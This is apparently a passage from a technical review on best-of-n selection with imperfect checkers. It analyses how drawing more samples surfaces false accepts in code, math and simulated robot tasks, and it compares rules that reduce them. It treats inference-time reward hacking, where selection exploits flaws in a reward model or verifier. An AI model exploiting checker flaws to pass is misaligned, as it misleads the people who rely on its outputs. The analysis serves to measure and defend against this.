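An answer first accepted after many attempts probably belongs to a hard prompt, where a passing answer is more often wrong. On any single prompt, though, a late acceptance is no more likely to be wrong than an early one. This explains why Stroebl and colleagues found that, over all tasks, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts allowed. Most tasks were either easy or hard for the model, so it finished the easy ones within a few attempts, and most of those that remained were hard.

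The earlier simplified values for Llama 3.1 8B show how quickly this happens if 80% of the tasks are easy. With these values, 87% of draws are correct on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, and the false positive rate is 25% on both.

| Attempt | Hard tasks among those still open | False share of programs accepted on this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 9% |
| 2 | 63% | 27% |
| 3 | 92% | 51% |
| 4 | 99% | 61% |

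The share of tasks with a correct program still rises with each attempt, because an attempt on an open task can't lower that share. Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does.

Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each correct program a value of 1, each false accept a penalty, and each task without a passing program zero. They averaged the total over 1,000 random orderings of the samples. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero, meaning it would have been better not to use the model at all. These results ignore the cost of computing, which would favour even fewer attempts.

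Suppose a correct program has a value of 1 and a false accept does k times as much harm as a correct program does good. If a share f of accepted programs are wrong, the average value of an accepted program is (1 − f) − kf, which is positive only if f is below 1/(1 + k). For k = 4 this threshold is 20%, so in the table above the second attempt already does more harm than good. For k = 2 the threshold is 33%, and the best number of attempts is two.

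The best number of attempts varies between models. The false share climbed steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command families, so the best number for those families was much higher when the penalty for a false accept was low. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. They also did not measure how much harm a false accept does in practice, and a penalty of 4 is only one of the values they tried.

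The false accepts also tended to be worse code in other ways. They followed the prompt's instructions on naming style, commenting and length less often than correct programs did. A preference for tidy code might therefore help to rank programs that pass the checker, although the researchers did not test this.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Mathematics benchmarks usually check only the final answer. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read the solutions step by step. They counted a false positive when the answer was right but the solution contained a serious gap or error. Annotators ignored slips that did not affect the answer and errors that the model corrected. The paper's "false positive rate" is a false share, since its denominator is all solutions with the right answer.

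One experiment used 90 AIME problems, with solutions from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. A reward model either picked the best of N solutions or weighted a vote among their answers. As N grew, accuracy generally rose under both automatic and human grading, but the two accuracies differed at every N. Extra samples produced more sound solutions here but did not eliminate unsound ones.

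Model size did not reliably predict the false share. With 256 samples per AIME problem, the specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct had a lower false share than the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors. This complicates the finding of Stroebl and colleagues that weaker models produce more false accepts, because a small model can be strong in its own field. Both studies found a larger false share on harder problems.

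The human labels are also limited because they depend on how strict the annotator is. An annotator who accepts an omitted step as shorthand will find fewer false positives than one who requires every step. A model was not a good replacement for the annotators, since even GPT-4o performed poorly at detecting the flawed solutions that people had identified.

### Robot actions chosen in simulation

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-n on a robot, where a false accept can cause a collision. The base model, π0.5, turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. At each decision, it proposed up to 75 short movement sequences. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one before deciding again. The robot was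 itself simulated, so the researchers could compare the predictions with what happened.

The experiment added errors only to the checker. One version misjudged object positions by random amounts with a standard deviation of 10 cm along each axis. In the other two, the predicted robot arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The experiment covered 60 cases from the LIBERO-Safety benchmark, with ten runs for each case and setting.

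Across all cases, more candidates still helped on average, but less than with an accurate checker.

| Checker | Candidates per decision | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one candidate) | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Flawed, average of three versions | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On some tasks, safe completion fell as the number of candidates rose. On a set of tasks near simulated human hands, with a checker that overestimated the arm's response, it fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. On a soda-can handover task, it fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they showed the effect, and the numbers of runs are small. The soda-can result is a drop from five successes in ten runs to one, and among 60 cases, chance alone would produce a drop that large fairly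 often. Khattar and colleagues note that theoretical work, including a paper by Khalaf and colleagues, predicts such declines at large n.

A separate analysis gives stronger evidence that selection finds false accepts. The researchers saved all 75 candidates from each decision, discarded those that the flawed checker predicted to be unsafe, and chose the remaining one with the best progress score. Every unsafe choice was therefore a false accept. On the same decisions, this rule chose an unsafe candidate 95 times when limited to the first five candidates and 161 times when applied to all 75.

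The increase is only 1.7-fold for 15 times as many candidates. The formula gives an increase of about 15-fold if false accepts are rare, independent and always ranked first. In some situations, unsafe candidates that looked safe may have been common enough to appear among the first five, while in others safe candidates may have scored higher than the unsafe ones.

A single run can involve many more than n draws. It lasts up to 200 steps with a new decision every five, so with 75 candidates per decision, the checker may score 3,000 in total. If each candidate had an independent 0.001 probability of being a false accept, 95% of full-length runs would include at least one false accept.

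### A test of softer selection

Khattar and colleagues also tried soft best-of-n, the randomised rule described earlier. They used 75 candidates per decision and varied β, which sets how strongly the rule favours high scores.

| Error in the checker | Best β tried | Safe completion, hard → soft | Violations, hard → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
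| Arm responds too strongly | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

The improvements are modest, and the best β depends on the kind of error. The table probably overstates the improvements somewhat, because it shows the β that did best for each kind of error on those same runs. At β = 0.5 the rule was so close to random choice that most of the benefit of selection disappeared.

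Reweighting safety and progress to suit each kind of error gave mixed results. On the tasks near human hands, safe completion had fallen between 30 and 75 candidates, but with the new weights it rose from 80% to 86%. Over all held-out cases with the same error, the new weights made little difference, and for the arm that responded too weakly, they made both safety and completion worse.

### Measurements of p and of the 1/p scale

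None of these studies found the sample count at which accuracy fell and compared it with 1/p, using a separately measured p. Stroebl and colleagues came closest to measuring p because they labelled every sample, but they reported false shares instead. With a pass/fail checker, accuracy would level off anyway rather than collapse at 1/p. Khattar and colleagues counted how often selection returned a false accept as n grew, which tests the effect of selection without estimating p for each decision.

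Dorner and colleagues derived the np bound and estimated ROC curves that could be used to calculate p, but they tested predictions of accuracy, not of the waiting time. Yano and colleagues fitted score distributions and calculated a turning point from the fit. Wang and colleagues labelled the selected solutions, which gives the share that are false at each N but not the single-draw probability.

Sample sizes also limited how rare a false accept each study could have found. A false accept with probability 0.001 would be absent from a task's 200 samples 82% of the time, and one with probability 0.0001 would be absent from a question's 1,000 answers 90% of the time. Brown and colleagues released 10,000 responses per problem, which are better suited to a direct test. A researcher could use half of the responses to a problem to estimate how often a wrong one outscores every correct one, then check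 whether accuracy on the other half falls at the predicted n.

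## Which changes to the checker or the selection rule reduce false accepts?

In the running example, a draw is correct and accepted 20% of the time and a false accept 0.1% of the time. If false accepts score highest, best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time. A developer can lower that rate by making false accepts rarer, drawing fewer samples, or choosing differently among the samples. Any of these changes can also lose correct answers, and how many are lost depends mostly on how common correct answers are.

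### Adding a second check

Suppose a second check rejects 99% of the false accepts that pass the first. Then p falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, the average number of draws needed to find a false accept rises from 1,000 to 100,000, and best-of-1,000 returns a false accept 1% of the time. If the second check also rejects one correct answer in ten, the loss hardly matters here, because 1,000 draws still contain about 180 correct answers that pass both checks. On the hard prompt from earlier, where only 0.01% of draws are correct and accepted, the same loss lowers the chance of finding a correct answer in 1,000 draws from 9.5% to 8.6%.

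A third check of the same quality would multiply the average wait by another 100 if its errors were independent of the others'. But the false accepts that passed both checks might all come from a flaw that every check shares, such as a lack of tests with decimal inputs. Let s be the chance that one draw is a false accept caused by this shared flaw. Adding more checks with the same flaw can't reduce p below s. If s is 0.00001, the average wait stays at 100,000 draws after the third check is added. The developer can't tell which case applies from the second check's 99% catch rate, because it is the same in both.

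Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models checks whose verdicts are partially correlated. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a check, so it passes k checks with probability α^k. The share of wrong answers that pass all k checks is the average of α^k over wrong answers. In Han's example, half of the answers are wrong, and each check accepts every correct answer and 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers that pass five checks would be wrong, and 0.0006% of those that pass ten. If two checks' verdicts on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, these figures rise to 4.7% and 1.8%.

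Wrong answers that pass several checks mostly have a high α, just as prompts that remain after many draws mostly have a low p. In this example, the first check catches 70% of the wrong answers, but the tenth catches only 14% of those that reach it.

Long chains of checks can raise the share of accepted answers that are wrong if the checks also reject correct answers. In another of Han's examples, a check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, yet nearly all the answers that pass a long enough chain are wrong. This happens when a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones almost always pass.

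Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, but other researchers have measured how much the errors of language-model judges overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. Independent judges with the same error rates would have done so on fewer than one item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time.

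A panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ is equivalent, by a standard formula, to k/(1 + (k−1)φ) independent judges. Kohli's nine judges, with φ = 0.39, are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and a panel of any size with that correlation is equivalent to fewer than 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten judges is equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

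Neither panel value gives s, because the formula is for majority votes and the items were not one base model's outputs. But the 51 items show that a blind spot shared by many judges can be fairly common. Han therefore recommends adding a different kind of check, such as a tool or an outside source of evidence. A tester can estimate the correlation between verdicts by collecting at least two on each of the base model's own wrong outputs, but telling a true blind spot from a high α takes many more.

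### Patching the flaws that turn up

After finding a false accept, a developer can fix the flaw that let it through. If each flaw accounts for a separate part of p, a patch removes one part and leaves the rest, so the average wait for another false accept grows only as fast as the remaining p shrinks. The table gives this wait, in draws, if p starts at 0.001 and the developer patches the largest flaws first.

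| Flaws patched | 100 flaws of equal size | Sizes in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | Each flaw half the size of the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,010 | 2,550 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 1,053 | 9,070 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 1,111 | 17,300 | 1,024,000 |

Ten patches multiply the wait by 1.1 in the first column and by about 1,000 in the last. A developer who has found only a few flaws usually can't tell which column applies.

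Software engineers have a bound on the remaining p that doesn't require knowing the flaws' sizes. A flaw of size q goes unfound for N draws with probability (1−q)^N, so on average it contributes q(1−q)^N to the remaining p. This product is always below 1/(eN), because testers find large flaws quickly and small ones add little. With k flaws at the start, the expected remaining p is therefore at most k/(eN), or about 0.00012 for ten flaws and 30,000 draws. Bishop and Bloomfield proved a version of this bound for a program's failure rate over time in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*.

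The bound assumes that the tester recognises every false accept, and that each patch removes its flaw completely without adding a new one. Calculating it also requires the number of flaws, which the developer has to guess. The developer can avoid guessing by running a fresh audit of the patched checker, of the size calculated earlier. Patches can also be too broad. For example, rejecting every program that contains `int` would remove the false accept from HumanEval, but it would also reject many correct programs.

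### Drawing fewer samples

The probability that n draws contain a false accept is at most np, so capping n at c/p keeps that probability at or below c. For c = 1% and p = 0.001, the cap is ten draws. When p is unknown, the audit rule given earlier sets the cap instead, and a cap of ten draws requires an audit of 3,000 draws that finds no false accepts.

Capping the pool at ten draws leaves about 11% of pools without a correct answer, compared with 0.5% of pools of 24. No cap works well on the hard prompt, because a 50% chance of drawing a correct answer requires about 6,900 draws, and a pool of that size contains a false accept 99.9% of the time.

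A cap on samples also has to count those drawn across repeated runs. Someone who runs best-of-ten a hundred times and keeps the highest-scoring answer overall has drawn 1,000 samples. The stopping rule of Yano and colleagues sets a cap from unlabelled scores, but those scores can't reveal a false accept that hasn't been sampled yet.

### Picking at random among the high scorers

As shown earlier, returning a random accepted output instead of the top-scoring one keeps the rate of false accepts at 0.5%. But it also loses any benefits of selecting by score, such as speed or a reliable preference for correct answers.

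A graded checker has no natural set of accepted outputs to pick from. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes drawing N samples and returning one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. This makes no output more than M times as likely as in a single draw. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, the rule picks from the top 100 samples. On average, one of these is a false accept, and the rest are almost always correct. The rule therefore returns a correct answer 99% of the time and a false accept 1% of the time.

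Best-of-ten also multiplies the probability of a false accept by at most ten, but it is correct only 88% of the time because some of its pools contain no correct answer. The random pick from the top tenth is more accurate because it uses 100 times as many draws. It also needs a suitable M. With M = 10 on the hard prompt, about 99% of the time it would return an output that the checker rejects.

Sriraman and Block devised this rule while asking whether best-of-n is a good rule in the first place. Huang and colleagues had shown in 2025 that it is suboptimal for raising the average true reward, given a limit on the reward model's squared error. Sriraman and Block instead measure success by the win rate, which is the chance that the returned output is truly better than a fresh draw, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's error by ε, the average disagreement between the model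 and the truth about which of two draws is better. Up to a constant factor, best-of-n then falls short of any target policy by at most

n·ε·log(1/ε) + E

where E is the part of the target's probability that would require making outputs more than n/log(1/ε) times as likely. They also prove that no other rule based on samples and scores can have a substantially better worst case than best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

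In the running example, the checker can differ from the truth on a pair only if the pair includes a false accept, so ε is at most 2p. The first term is then on the order of np, times a logarithm. A good choice of n is therefore well below 1/p, which agrees with the waiting-time arithmetic. In the corresponding bound for the random pick, M replaces n in the error term, so extra draws don't increase that term. These are proofs without experiments, but the bounds hold for any pattern of errors, including rare false accepts with the highest scores.

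### Tuning the rule on labelled outputs

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, look for the n at which true quality peaks. Let r(u) be the true quality of the output at rank u. The average quality under best-of-n is the integral of r(u)·n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1, and its derivative with respect to n is

∫ r(u) · (1/n + log u) · n·u^(n−1) du

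The factor 1/n + log u is negative when the rank u is below e^(−1/n) and positive when it is above. Khalaf and colleagues conclude from this single sign change that the derivative of average quality with respect to n also changes sign at most once. As n increases, average quality would then only rise, only fall, or have exactly one turning point.

The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, but it is false in that generality. Suppose that in the running example false accepts outscore nearly all correct answers, but one draw in a million is a correct answer that outscores every false accept. Accuracy rises to 97% at 24 draws, falls to 0.8% near 7,000 and climbs back to 63% at a million, so it changes direction twice. The proof applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n. The same result does support a narrower theorem, which is that if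 true quality changes direction at most once from the lowest score to the highest, then average quality changes direction at most once as n grows. The original running example meets this condition when false accepts score highest.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the turning point using a set of outputs that have both the checker's score and a true score, which could come from a stronger but more expensive judge. It converts the checker's scores to ranks and solves for the n where the derivative is zero. It can also tune the β of soft best-of-n for a fixed number of draws.

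With exact probabilities for the running example, HedgeTune would choose 24 draws, and best-of-n would then return a false accept 2.4% of the time. HedgeTune allows this rate because it maximises average quality, and here a false accept counts as no worse than any other wrong answer. With 1,000 labelled outputs instead of exact probabilities, there is a 37% chance that none is a false accept. Quality would then appear to rise up to the top of the ranking, and HedgeTune would not limit the number of draws. It therefore needs about as many labels as the audits described earlier.

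Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. It is designed to approximate the tilted distribution, which gives the highest average score for a given KL divergence. When scores are uniform between 0 and 1, its divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum for the same average score. It does not specifically guard against rare false accepts, and at an average of 1,000 draws it returns a false accept 63% of the time, the same as best-of-n.

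The next table compares the rules on the running example, with false accepts scoring highest.

| Rule | Draws | Returns a false accept | Returns a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1,000 | 63% | 37% |
| Best-of-n with a cap | 10 | 1.0% | 88% |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 9 | 10 on average | 1.0% | 86% |
| Soft best-of-n on ranks, β = 10 | 1,000 | about 1.0% | about 86% |
| Random pick from the top tenth | 1,000 | 1.0% | 99% |
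| Random accepted output | 1,000 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

Khalaf and colleagues ran the experiment on these rules that comes closest to planting top-scoring false accepts. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made true quality fall as the score rose within a top slice of the scores. When that slice was the top 5%, well-tuned soft best-of-n had about 10% higher average quality than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws. But on average one draw in 20 lands in the top 5%, so the experiment didn't test rare errors.

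Their second experiment selected answers with small reward models trained on preference data, some of which had 25% of its labels wrong. A larger reward model's scores served as the measure of true quality. When quality rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. When selecting by the small model's scores lowered true quality from the start, it was best not to select at all. Khattar and colleagues likewise found that soft selection helped their simulated robot only modestly.

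### Penalising unusual outputs

A reward model is most reliable on outputs like those it saw in training. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) therefore lower the scores of outputs that look unusual, a method they call "caution". They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses from the base model, which requires no labels. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar text, so its error measures how unusual a response is. They subtract a multiple of this error from each response's score and select the response with the highest result.

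The test used a small Llama model and a reward model called OASST, with a predictor trained only on GSM8K. The table gives accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

| Test set | Reward model alone, peak → 512 | With the penalty, peak → 512 | Penalty alone, peak → 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
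| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. The experiment is therefore better evidence about very poor reward models than about good checkers with rare flaws. Part of the gain may come from formatting. In the paper's example, the reward model favoured a wrong response that lacked the required answer line, an omission a simple rule could have caught.

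The penalty acts as a second check against rare false accepts. If it pushed 99% of them below the correct answers, it would take 100 times as many samples, on average, to draw one that it missed. The ones it missed would look ordinary, like the one-line HumanEval program with the stray `int`. The method also loses correct answers that look strange, and these may be the ones worth searching for on a hard problem.

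*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the strength of selection for each prompt. It combines soft best-of-n, whose weights grow exponentially with the score, with a more pessimistic rule whose weights grow linearly. If scores equal ranks in the running example and weights are proportional to them, the pessimistic rule returns a false accept 0.2% of the time, but a correct answer only 36%. Best-of-Tails moves between the two rules according to the highest scores in the pool, about 32 of them for 1,000 samples. It selects more cautiously when many samples score near the maximum, and more aggressively to find high scores when they are rare.

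In tests with up to 1,024 samples, ordinary and soft best-of-n eventually lost accuracy as n grew, and the pessimistic rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher maximum accuracy than the pessimistic rule and avoided the decline. These tests used ordinary imperfect reward models on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and instruction-following tasks. A rare, top-scoring false accept is harder for Best-of-Tails to handle, because the score distribution has the same shape whether the rare high scorer is wrong or excellent. Hsu and colleagues also warn that a score distribution with several separate peaks can distort their estimate, and a distinct group of false accepts would produce such a peak.

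### Voting among small pools

The correct answer is often best-of-n's most likely result, even when it is far from certain. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) uses this to select an answer. The method draws N outputs, then builds thousands of smaller pools, each by picking m of the N at random with repeats allowed. It takes the top-scoring output from each pool and returns the final answer that appears most often among them. The resampling requires no further outputs from the model.

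The pool size m must be much smaller than N. With m = N, the overall top scorer would appear in about 63% of the pools and win the vote every time, so the method would select the same answer as best-of-n. Setting m to the square root of N worked about as well as a more elaborate adaptive choice.

This works very well in the running example if all correct outputs share one final answer. With 1,000 draws, m is 31. A single false accept appears in only 3% of the small pools, and a correct answer wins nearly all the others. The false accept can win the vote only once a small pool is more likely than not to contain one, which happens at an m of about 693, or roughly 480,000 draws. Best-of-n reaches the same 50% risk at 693 draws.

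The vote discards rare correct answers as effectively as rare false accepts. If each draw had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct and the checker always ranked correct answers first, best-of-1,000 would return a correct answer 63% of the time, but the vote would almost never return one. Rakhsha and colleagues saw a milder form of this loss when they replaced N with m, which hurt most on questions where the reward model was accurate and the base model was weak.

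The method beat best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of five benchmarks, three base models and two reward models. With one of the reward models and 128 samples from Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 51.6% to 62.9%. An ordinary vote weighted by reward also reached 62.9%, so that gain may come more from voting than from the small pools. None of the tests included rare false accepts planted on purpose. The method needs final answers that can match exactly, so it can't be used for essays. It would work for programs only if a developer first grouped them by what they do.
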